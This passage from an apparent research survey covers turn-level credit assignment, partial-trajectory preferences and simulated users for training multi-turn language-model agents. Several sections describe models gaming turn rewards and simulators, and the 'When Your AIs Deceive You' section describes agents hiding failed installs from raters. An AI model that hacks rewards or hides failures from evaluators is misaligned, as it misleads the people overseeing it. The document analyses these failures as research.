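Suppose an agent clicks the wrong product in one run, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it, earning a reward of 1. In another run, it moves to the next page and fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the three actions taken from the results page earn 0.95 for the right product, 0.86 for the wrong one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting the average of 0.60 gives +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. The order is correct, but the wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

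GiGPO beat GRPO by more than 12 points on ALFWorld and more than 9 on WebShop, with no extra runs. It assumes that states recur and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. The first assumption often fails even in ALFWorld, where *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that 30–36% of steps had no matching state and so received no step-level credit.

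Their method, ProxMO, compares each step with similar states instead of identical ones. It measures similarity by shared words, with rare words counting for more, and subtracts a weighted average of the rewards in the group:

$$A_h^{(i)} = R_h^{(i)} - \sum_j w_{ij}R_h^{(j)}, \qquad w_{ij} \propto e^{\,\text{sim}(s_h^{(i)},\,s_h^{(j)})/0.1}.$$

ProxMO also gives more credit for successes on hard tasks and less blame for failures on easy ones, but at the published settings this changes the run-level credit by at most 2.3%. Fang and colleagues report these success rates for Qwen2.5 models:

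| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 67.2% |
| GiGPO | 85.2% | 89.5% | 62.3% | 74.8% |
| ProxMO | 90.6% | 94.5% | 67.1% | 76.5% |

GiGPO does not work in open conversation because two conversations from the same prompt usually differ after the first message and so share only the opening state. ProxMO can still be applied, but it assigns almost no credit. It compares each run's reward with a weighted average that includes that same reward. With eight runs whose states have a similarity of 0.5, the run's own reward gets about 95% of the weight, so less than 5% of its difference from the other runs remains. Similar wording is also an unreliable sign that two conversations are in similar states, since a user who wants a refund and one who does not may write nearly the same sentence.

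### Inferring turn rewards from the final result

Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), the method of Wang and colleagues, needs neither repeated states nor a reference solution for its critic. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict the final result from the log-ratios that also appear in DPO. Each turn gets the score

$$g_h = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

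and training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until $\sigma(\sum_h g_h)$ matches the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. A normalised version then shares out the actual result $u(\tau)$:

$$\text{reward for turn } h = u(\tau)\,\frac{e^{g_h/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/\eta}}.$$

If the third of ten turns scores 2, the others score 0 and $\eta = 1$, the third turn gets 45% of the result and each other turn about 6%. A small $\eta$ gives nearly everything to the third turn, and a large $\eta$ splits the result evenly. When the result is zero, every turn gets zero, so the normalised rewards cannot show which turn ruined a conversation.

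The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and a simulated user on maths tutoring, document writing and medical consultations. With the reinforcement learning method RLOO, giving every turn the same final reward produced a maths accuracy of 29.1% and a diagnosis score of 65.1, and normalised ITPO raised these to 32.5% and 69.2. Splitting the reward at random reached 30.0% on maths, so part of the maths gain may not come from identifying which turns deserved credit.

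Three experts also marked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and normalised ITPO agreed with 48 of the 64 choices. Random selection would match about 16. Gemini 3 Pro, a strong general model, matched 58 when asked directly, more than ITPO's trained rewards did. Wang and colleagues argue that calling such a judge throughout training is too slow. The judge they compared in training was a much smaller model.

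ITPO comes closest to open conversation because it needs only a score at the end. But the scores in these tests relied on a known answer, a target document or a model that graded the diagnosis. Like multi-turn DPO, ITPO can credit a message for a lucky reply before it, and this error could grow with real users, whose replies vary more.

### Reading a reward from the model's own activations

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) derives turn rewards from the internal activity of the model being trained. It learns to do this in advance from individual steps labelled correct or incorrect, including steps that follow an error planted by GPT-4o-mini, rather than inferring the rewards from final results.

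The planted errors exposed a serious problem. A simple classifier on the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text) did well when the earlier steps were correct. After an error, it tended to rate a turn that continued the mistake above one that repaired it. Hidden states seem to reflect whether a turn fits the preceding text, and a repair does not fit. Attention patterns, which show what earlier text the model draws on, were more reliable after errors and less so otherwise. PAIR therefore uses two classifiers:

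$$s_1 = \sigma(w_1^\top \mathbf{h} + b_1), \qquad s_2 = \sigma(w_2^\top[\mathbf{a};s_1] + b_2),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\mathbf{a}$ summarises the attention patterns, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The second classifier corrects the first. Training then rewards each turn according to $s_2$ and how it compares with the average of earlier turns. Computing the score takes about 0.2 milliseconds per step, compared with 500 for a call to an outside judge.

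On ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use software tools, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% with PAIR, 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini as a judge of each step and 38.8% with the final result alone. On the smaller GTA benchmark, the scores were 24.9%, 23.9% and 18.5%. Only 53 GTA tasks counted towards the score, so PAIR's one-point lead over the judge there is weak evidence that PAIR is better.

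Of all these methods, PAIR depends most on checkable steps. A tool call can be checked for wrong arguments, but there is no agreed label for whether a joke came at the right moment. People could label such turns by preference, but that would bring back the short-sighted judgements that conversation-level labels were meant to avoid.

### Are turn rewards worth the risk?

A model trained on turn rewards may learn to raise those rewards without improving the conversation. In PAIR's experiments, for example, success on GTA fell to 13.7% with the hidden-state classifier as the reward, below the 18.5% from training on final results alone. Higher learning rates also drove PAIR's own reward to its limits within 100 steps, after which success dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues chose a learning rate low enough that the model did not learn to exploit the classifier within 500 steps. They also report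 the best checkpoint from each run, and in a sweep of nine runs, the final checkpoint was never the best.

SWEET-RL failed in a similar way when its critic summed the log-ratios in a turn instead of averaging them. The model wrote shorter and shorter messages, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. Zhou and colleagues found that a message's length and format easily biased an off-the-shelf judge, Llama-3.1-8B, even when it was given the reference code.

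These risks may be worth accepting because final rewards alone can be too sparse to learn from. On Automation Bench, which checks the end state of automated tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model tested by Ren and colleagues scored zero before training. It reached 4.3% with GRPO, which gives every turn in a run the same signal, 11.7% with PPO, which uses a critic, and 13.3% with their method. The argument is weaker for short exchanges. In ITPO's medical consultations, where the model writes only about a thousand tokens in total, the final reward alone raised the diagnosis score from 25.5 to 65.1, and dividing it among turns added four points.

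The two kinds of error also respond differently to more data. Noise from a final verdict averages out, while a biased turn reward misleads the model more consistently the longer it trains. Ren and colleagues' method has a setting $\lambda$ that trades one against the other:

$$A_h = \sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\delta_{h+k}, \qquad \delta_h = V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h),$$

with the final result taking the place of $V(s_{h+1})$ at the last turn. If $\lambda = 1$, the sum collapses to the final result minus $V(s_h)$. The critic makes that prediction before the model responds, so its errors add noise but cannot favour one response over another. If $\lambda = 0$, the credit for every turn but the last depends entirely on the critic, biases included. The best of the three values they tried was 0.8, which gives a change five turns later about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

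Final results can also be used to check a turn reward. Zhou and colleagues did this in ColBench by using different critics to select each message and measuring how often the finished code passed its tests. SWEET-RL's critic gave the highest pass rate. For open conversation, people would have to judge the endings, but the branching calculation is more favourable here than it was for a single choice. If the responses that a turn reward favours succeed 60% of the time and the alternatives 50%, about 390 pairs of finished conversations would be enough to detect the difference, and each pair could branch from a different turn.

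## What do people reveal when they compare conversations or unfinished work?

When people compare unfinished conversations or extracts from a long task, they cannot see how each one turns out. Their choice may reflect what has happened so far, what they expect to happen next, or both.

Suppose a customer wants a refund. Each message uses up one point of the customer's patience, and the refund is worth ten points. In run A, the assistant has sent one message, which directs the customer to the shop's help page. In run B, it has sent two messages and found the order. A rater prefers A. The rater may have chosen it because it used fewer messages, or because they wrongly believed that the customer could get a refund through the help page.

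### Three models of a choice

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, compare three models of how people make such choices. Each model gives an unfinished run a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities. For a run that covers turns 1 to $k$, earns a reward $r(s_h,a_h)$ at each turn and stops in situation $s_{k+1}$, the scores are

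$$\begin{aligned}
\text{partial return} &= \sum_{h=1}^{k} r(s_h,a_h),\\
\text{cumulative advantage} &= \sum_{h=1}^{k}\big[Q^*(s_h,a_h)-V^*(s_h)\big],\\
\text{bootstrapped return} &= \sum_{h=1}^{k} r(s_h,a_h)+V(s_{k+1}).
\end{aligned}$$

Partial return counts only the reward so far. Cumulative advantage measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available, using $Q^*$ and $V^*$, the values under the best policy. Bootstrapped return adds the rater's estimate $V$ of future reward, which may be wrong, to the reward so far.

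In the refund example, the customer in run A actually needs five more messages and the customer in run B needs one, so the two futures are worth 5 and 9. A rater who thinks the help page pays out at once puts A's future at 10. If these are the only two plans available, the scores are:

| Model and belief | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage, correct belief | −3 | 0 |
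| Cumulative advantage, wrong belief | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return, correct belief | 4 | 7 |
| Bootstrapped return, wrong belief | 9 | 7 |

A rater who counts messages prefers A. A rater with the wrong belief also prefers A, whether they judge by cumulative advantage or bootstrapped return. These two models give the same margins here because, when each action has a predictable result and $V$ is the value of the best policy, their scores differ only by the value of the starting point, which both runs share.

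A learner draws different conclusions under these two models. Suppose it knows that the help page is a dead end. Under the cumulative advantage model, it assumes that the rater knows this too, so it can explain the choice only if sending people to the help page is good in itself. Under the bootstrapped model, it can attribute the choice to $V$, meaning that the rater expected something good to follow.

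### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy prove an alignment theorem for the bootstrapped model, with finite sets of situations and actions. It needs two assumptions:

1. Some reward function describes what the rater wants, so that of two uncertain futures the rater prefers the one with more expected reward in the long run.
2. The rater imagines some policy and some rule for how the environment responds, and prefers one unfinished run to another exactly when they would prefer the whole imagined future that begins with it.

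The imagined rule can be false, but the rater must believe that the starting point doesn't affect how often each situation occurs in the long run. This excludes a rater who thinks that one early mistake ruins everything that follows.

Under these assumptions, at least one pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all the rater's choices between unfinished runs, and in every such pair, $r$ ranks futures as the rater would. The proof subtracts the long-run average reward that the rater expects from the reward at each step. That average depends on the rater's beliefs, but it is the same at every step, so subtracting it does not change how endless futures rank.

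The next table shows whether unlimited comparisons are guaranteed to recover the right goals. For raters who use cumulative advantage, the table covers only learners that know how the environment really works.

| What the rater uses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | If beliefs are correct | If beliefs are correct | If beliefs are correct |
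| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner is safest assuming the bootstrapped model, because partial return is the special case where $V$ is zero. That assumption still fails if the rater judges decisions by their advantage and has false beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the model with two simulated raters on a 25-square grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both raters, though it took about 15,000 comparisons of three-step runs to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both runs in a pair ended on the same square, because $V$ then cancels.

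That cancellation is hard to get in conversation, because two different conversations never end in the same situation if the situation is the whole transcript. A model with $r=0$ everywhere and $V$ equal to the rater's overall opinion would then fit every choice between conversations, and we would learn nothing from it about the rater's goals. Applying the theorem to language models would require a coarser description of the situation, such as what the user knows and still needs, and the grid experiment does not show how to find one.

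### Do people's expectations affect their choices?

An experiment suggests that people's beliefs about an agent's ability affect which behavior they prefer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked participants to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it badly, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, others had watched it crash, and a third group had seen neither.

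Of 259 people recruited, 138 remained in the analysis after attention checks and balancing. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious videos more than those who had seen good driving did ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and the third group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent's ability influence preferences, but it gives little indication of how strongly they do so in conversation.

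Dandekar and colleagues propose a model in which the rater computes advantages under the policy the rater expects the agent to follow, rather than under the best policy. In the football example, a rater who overestimates how well the agent uses replies will approve of too many clarifying questions.

Correct beliefs about an agent's errors are not always the most useful ones. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the labels took its random moves into account and −8.5 when they were made as if the agent were perfect. When the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, it scored higher with labels made as if it were perfect (3.1 against 1.5). Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative runs by the current model before they label anything. This takes little effort, but developers could abuse it by showing only flattering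 runs.

### Raters who see only part of a run

Even after a conversation has finished, a rater may have to guess what happened out of sight. People who use an assistant often see its answer but not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ of each run and has a belief $B(\tau'\mid o)$ about which run produced it. If the rater prefers whichever run has the higher expected score under that belief, then reward learning recovers

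$$u_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(\tau))}\big[u(\tau')\big]$$

in place of the true score $u(\tau)$. More labels do not help, because they only measure more precisely how good each run looks.

One of their examples, with simpler numbers, shows the effect. An agent can try to install a package leaving error messages visible, try with them suppressed, or not try. Either kind of attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2, not trying 0, a visible failure −3 and a hidden failure −4. A visible attempt is therefore worth −0.5 on average and a suppressed one −1, so not trying is the best policy.

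The rater sees only a log, and an empty log can mean either a hidden failure or no attempt. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values an empty log at −0.4, so suppressing errors appears to be the best policy, with a value of 0.8. A suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90% values an empty log at −3.6, so installing without suppressing errors appears best, although not trying to install would have been better.

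Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means paying a real cost to make a good impression. Their theorem shows that at least one of them must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not look best, provided that each run always produces the same observation. Let $J$ be a policy's true average score, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent one, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

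$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. So either $E^+$ rises (deceptive inflation) or $E^-$ falls (overjustification). The argument does not assume any intention to deceive, and it also applies to DPO because DPO fits the same verdicts.

Accounting for the rater's blind spots helps only partly. When a rater cannot tell some runs apart, the labels reveal only the average value of those runs, so two rewards with the same averages fit the labels equally well. In four toy cases with synthetic raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the rater's beliefs found it in three.

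*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler option for some cases, training the reward model only on what the rater saw. The paper points out that a reward model trained on full runs may learn to attribute the rater's impression to hidden actions when it came from the visible log. A model trained on the log alone might detect a suppressed error when given the full run, but this depends on how well it generalises.

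Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work in which trained language models developed deceptive behaviour when evaluators had partial information or too little time. A cleaner test would train one model on labels from people who saw the tool logs and another on labels from people who did not, then compare how often each hides a failure. Nobody appears to have published such a test for long conversations.

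### Training a reward model on whole conversations

Because human comparisons of long conversations are expensive, developers often use reward models instead. But most preference datasets contain single responses, or conversations that differ only in the last turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, create pairs that differ over several turns, without human labels:

1. Take the opening turns of a conversation from an existing preference dataset.
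2. Continue it twice, for up to five turns, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant.
3. In one continuation, answer each message normally. In the other, have the assistant invent a related but different request at every turn and answer that instead.
4. Delete the invented requests, so that the second assistant appears to keep missing the point, and label the first conversation as better.

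The team added 31,000 of these pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and continued with whichever reply the reward model scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the finished conversations. On 1,000 prompts from two datasets, it preferred those guided by the new reward model to those guided by one trained only on the ordinary pairs, generally by a wider margin with more candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn benchmark, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with the largest gain in reasoning.

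These results show that the extra pairs help, but they don't show that the reward model has learned to judge a conversation as a whole. The worse assistant answers the wrong question at every turn, so a model could detect the flaw from any one exchange. None of the pairs is designed to contain a reply that looks poor at first but improves the conversation later. Gemini also simulated the user, wrote the training conversations and picked the winners. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce bias and that they tested only short conversations.

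### How well do models judge long runs?

The benchmark *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports that concern about bias. It uses a model to generate pairs of conversations about a reference document, with a single flaw planted in one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. When GPT-5.5 generated the pairs, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 generated them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, while the order of the other 19 hardly changed.

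Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the judges with either generator. According to the fitted ratings, its odds of giving a fully correct answer on any given pair were about a thousand times those of the weakest judge. Weak judges tended to label every kind of flaw as evasion and often missed answers that should have been clarifying questions. They would therefore be poorly suited to teaching the skill that conversation-level training is supposed to improve.

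For agents, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built 1,171 pairs of complete tool-using runs. The best of their judges, Qwen-Plus, picked the better run 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters reached 69%. Accuracy varied with the number of turns:

| Turns in the run | Language models as judges | Reward models that output a score |
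|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The number of turns alone does not explain these results, since the shortest runs were harder to judge than the medium-length ones. The mix of tasks also changes with the number of turns, because tests of whether an agent needs a tool at all usually take only two. The amount of text had a clearer effect, with accuracy dropping sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance.

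The judges had the full log of every run but still rewarded appearances. They favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and sometimes preferred a run that completed the original plan after the user had changed it. Giving judges the full log therefore does not solve the problem if they cannot interpret it.

An imperfect judge can still help select among a few runs. When Qwen-Plus chose the best of four attempts on a separate tool-use benchmark, the score rose from 48.7 to 55.1, about half the gain that perfect selection would give. Training is a harder test of a judge than selection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that a reward model remained easy to game when it scored every reply in a simulated conversation, and that the policy exploited the same patterns as in single-turn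 training.

### Rater agreement and the cost of labels

No published study appears to report how human agreement or labelling time changes with length when people compare whole conversations. The closest figures come from related tasks. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators each processed 288 dialogues, recording the preferences users had expressed rather than comparing conversations. They were slower and less accurate with full dialogues (an average of 4.1 hours and 73% accuracy) than with a shorter format (2.9 hours and 84%).

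Simple ratings can be quick. For one dataset in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), workers made about 21,000 judgements on 467 short dialogues, at eight seconds each. At least three people rated each item, and the work took six minutes per dialogue in total. More detailed labels limit the length of the conversations. Participants in *AttuneBench* (2026) had to tag moods, compare replies and write an ideal reply at every turn, and only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns.

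Agreement depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs. Wang and colleagues had two people judge 291 pairs of agent runs and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests. In Zhou, Chen and colleagues' *PRMB* (2026), three licensed therapists all picked the same counselling reply in 84% of 200 pairs. They compared single replies that followed a summary of earlier sessions, and one reply in each pair had a deliberate defect.

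Raters agree much less about ordinary conversations. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), three outside raters scored natural dialogues. Their agreement on preference, measured on a similar scale (Krippendorff's alpha), was only 0.20 in one setting and 0.11 in another. The figures are not directly comparable, because scoring one dialogue is a different task from choosing between two. But benchmark designers look for pairs with a clear answer, and Wang and colleagues discarded pairs that stayed ambiguous after review, so their agreement figures are probably higher than everyday conversations would produce.

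For InterMT, Chen and colleagues had people rate each turn on four qualities, then the whole conversation on five, and base their preference on the combined scores. This stricter procedure increased agreement by 5 to 10 percentage points, but it may also draw raters' attention back to individual turns and away from the conversation as a whole.

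## Can simulated users stand in for people during training?

In multi-turn preference training, the user is nearly always another language model, partly because on-policy training needs many new conversations to score after every update. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people $10 for conversations that took 28 minutes on average. At those rates, a run of 100 updates with 64 conversations each would cost $64,000 and take about 3,000 hours of people's time. Every update would also have to wait for 64 people to finish.

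The other reason to use simulators is that they can be reset, which methods such as REFUEL need in order to compare two continuations of a conversation. Developers can give a simulator the same transcript twice, and the first continuation will not affect the second. A real person would remember the first one. Someone new could take over the transcript, but they did not write the first half and may want something else. A person can compare two replies to the same history side by side, but they can continue from only one, so developers don't learn how the other conversation would have ended.

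### CollabLLM and the multiturn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, uses a simulated user to look ahead. It gives each response a multiturn-aware reward, which is the expected score of the conversation that follows:

$$\mathrm{MR}(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau\mid g)\;\big|\;s_h,a_h\big].$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, which the simulator knows and the assistant does not. The average is over continuations in which the assistant and the simulated user take turns. If the continuations run to the end of the conversation and the assistant follows its current policy, this is the Q-value. The score has three parts:

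$$R(\tau\mid g) = S(\tau,y_g) - \min(\lambda n,\,1) + J(\tau).$$

The first part compares the result with a reference solution $y_g$, for example by running tests on code. The second is a penalty that grows with $n$, the number of tokens the user has to read and write. In the third, a judge model rates qualities such as how engaging the assistant was, on a scale from 0 to 1. For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The average maths conversation in the tests was longer than that even after training, so late in such a conversation a long reply may be penalised no more than a short one.

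One of the team's examples shows why looking ahead matters. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say how to treat punctuation or common words such as "the". One response is code that removes both, and another is a question about what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. The task score was zero for both, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a look-ahead of two turns, the question scored much higher.

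Simulating every conversation to its end takes a lot of computation, so CollabLLM looks ahead by at most $w$ turns and averages the results of three continuations per response. Each extra turn adds one message from the simulator and one from the assistant. Scoring two candidate responses at every turn of a ten-turn conversation takes 102 simulated exchanges with $w=2$ and 270 with no limit. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns on document writing and chose two as a compromise, although longer windows generally did better. A response gets no credit for benefits that appear after the window ends.

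GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. The assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, learned first from conversations generated by GPT-4o and then from its own. The three test tasks were writing documents that resemble one of 100 published articles, solving 600 programming problems, and solving 200 difficult maths problems. BLEU measures word overlap with the original article. The last column is a judge's rating of interactivity on the document task, out of 100.

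| Assistant | Documents (BLEU) | Code | Maths | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance over the prompted model, but this figure is relative. The gains of two points on code and four on maths are each only about one standard error, given the number of problems. Interactivity rose much more, but training rewarded a judge's rating of interactivity, and the same simulator played the user in both training and testing.

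The study with people is therefore more informative. Its 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Among those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The 17.6-point gap matches the headline gain in satisfaction and is about two standard errors. CollabLLM's users also spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns six and nine, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

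These results suggest that training with a simulator can help real users. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from looking ahead and how much from a reward for engagement, because no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards. Some participants also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. In a test on questions about short stories, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but its accuracy on clear questions fell from 90% to 72% because it asked for clarification it didn't need. Its simulated user had instructions to supply details whenever the assistant asked for them.

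### Which simulators train better assistants?

CollabLLM used one simulator throughout. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and the same two judge models, in conversations of up to five turns.

All four main simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three followed instructions to play a user: a basic one, one that started from real users' opening messages, and one with personas such as an impatient user. The fourth was fine-tuned to predict what people had written in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

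The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, both on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, and with human participants. It also gives the judges' scores, out of 100, when two of the simulators played the user.

| Simulator in training | WildBench wins | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Wins with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
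| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | Not tested |
| Personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator, by 12 with the fine-tuned one, and not measurably with people. An evaluation that used only the training simulator would have shown only the 20-point gain. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest with every simulator, including those not used in its training. With the 283 human participants, its win rate against the untrained assistant had a 95% interval of 54.3% to 61.8%, and it won 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained on the basic role-player.

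Larger simulators improved the assistant only when they were fine-tuned on real users' messages. With fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench was 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, respectively. Larger and newer role-playing models brought no significant gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real messages better.

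The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. WildBench's requests come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, which favours the fine-tuned simulator. The participants did only writing tasks, and on WildBench this simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in maths or code.

Participants in the human comparisons also judged single turns. They saw replies from two assistants, picked one and continued from there, so neither assistant ran a whole conversation alone. This may help explain why the basic role-player produced no gain here when a similar simulator seemed to work for CollabLLM, whose participants stayed with one assistant throughout. But the two studies also used different models and rewards, so the cause is unclear.

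### How simulated users differ from people

The largest direct comparison of people and simulators so far uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people do the 165 tasks with the same agent that 31 simulators used. The table shows some differences between people and GPT-4o, as shares of all user messages.

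| Kind of message | People | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, and to redirect the conversation politely where a person might complain. These counts are approximate because they come from matching word lists and text patterns, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a similar difference in politeness, with polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. Simulated users in that study also asked questions about twice as often as people did.

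This makes the agent's job easier. It succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with general-purpose models playing the user. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.4% to 84.4% with newer models as users, and the same 63.6% with people. If that human figure comes from the earlier study, which used an older agent, some of the larger gap is due to a better agent.

Simulated users also rate agents more generously than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality, but slightly lower for task completion. A training method that takes its final score from the simulated user would train the agent on both errors.

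The differences between simulated users and people are usually attributed to the models' training as assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) points out that such training rewards complete, well-organised text, while people phrase requests carelessly and refine them as they go. Telling the model to act differently only partly helps. *Lost in Simulation* narrowed some gaps by asking simulated users to be less polite. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some features moved closer to people's, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

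Fine-tuning on real messages does not always produce a realistic customer either. UserLM-8B, whose recipe Suh and colleagues followed for their best simulator, scored only 62.0 on the same index, below most of the general-purpose models. It sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on open-ended chat may struggle with τ-bench's long instructions and structured goals.

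Developers cannot rely on a judge model alone to assess how realistic simulated users are. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model scored simulated users higher for quality (0.851) than the reference dialogues (0.772). The rubric favored longer conversations with more follow-up messages, which the simulated users tended to have.

### Learning the simulator's quirks

Training can make these differences matter more because it optimizes the assistant to score highly with one particular simulated user. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that agrees with the assistant's mistakes. An assistant can then learn to win approval without solving the task.

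A predictable simulator makes it easier for an agent to overfit to the simulator's replies. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with the same simulated user at a low and a high temperature. The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned higher rewards sooner but did worse when tested. Its higher training reward was a sign that it had fitted itself to a narrow set of replies.

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, tested two ways to make simulated users more varied. In the first, the simulator writes several possible replies, assigns each a probability, and samples from them. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%. In the second, several simulators train alongside the assistant so that it cannot adapt only to one simulator's habits. This raised the improvement to as much as 14%. A study with people found similar gains.

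Both approaches add variety without fitting the simulator to records of real users, so realism may not be the only thing that makes a simulator useful. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator could have helped because its messages resembled people's, because they varied more, or both. Comparing it with a role-player whose messages vary equally would help separate the two explanations.

Phan and colleagues combined both ideas. They trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and rewarded it for 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question properly. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they scored higher with all nine simulators. No people took part in that test, so it shows that the skill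 transfers to new simulators but not that it transfers to real users.

### Is an imperfect simulator better than none?

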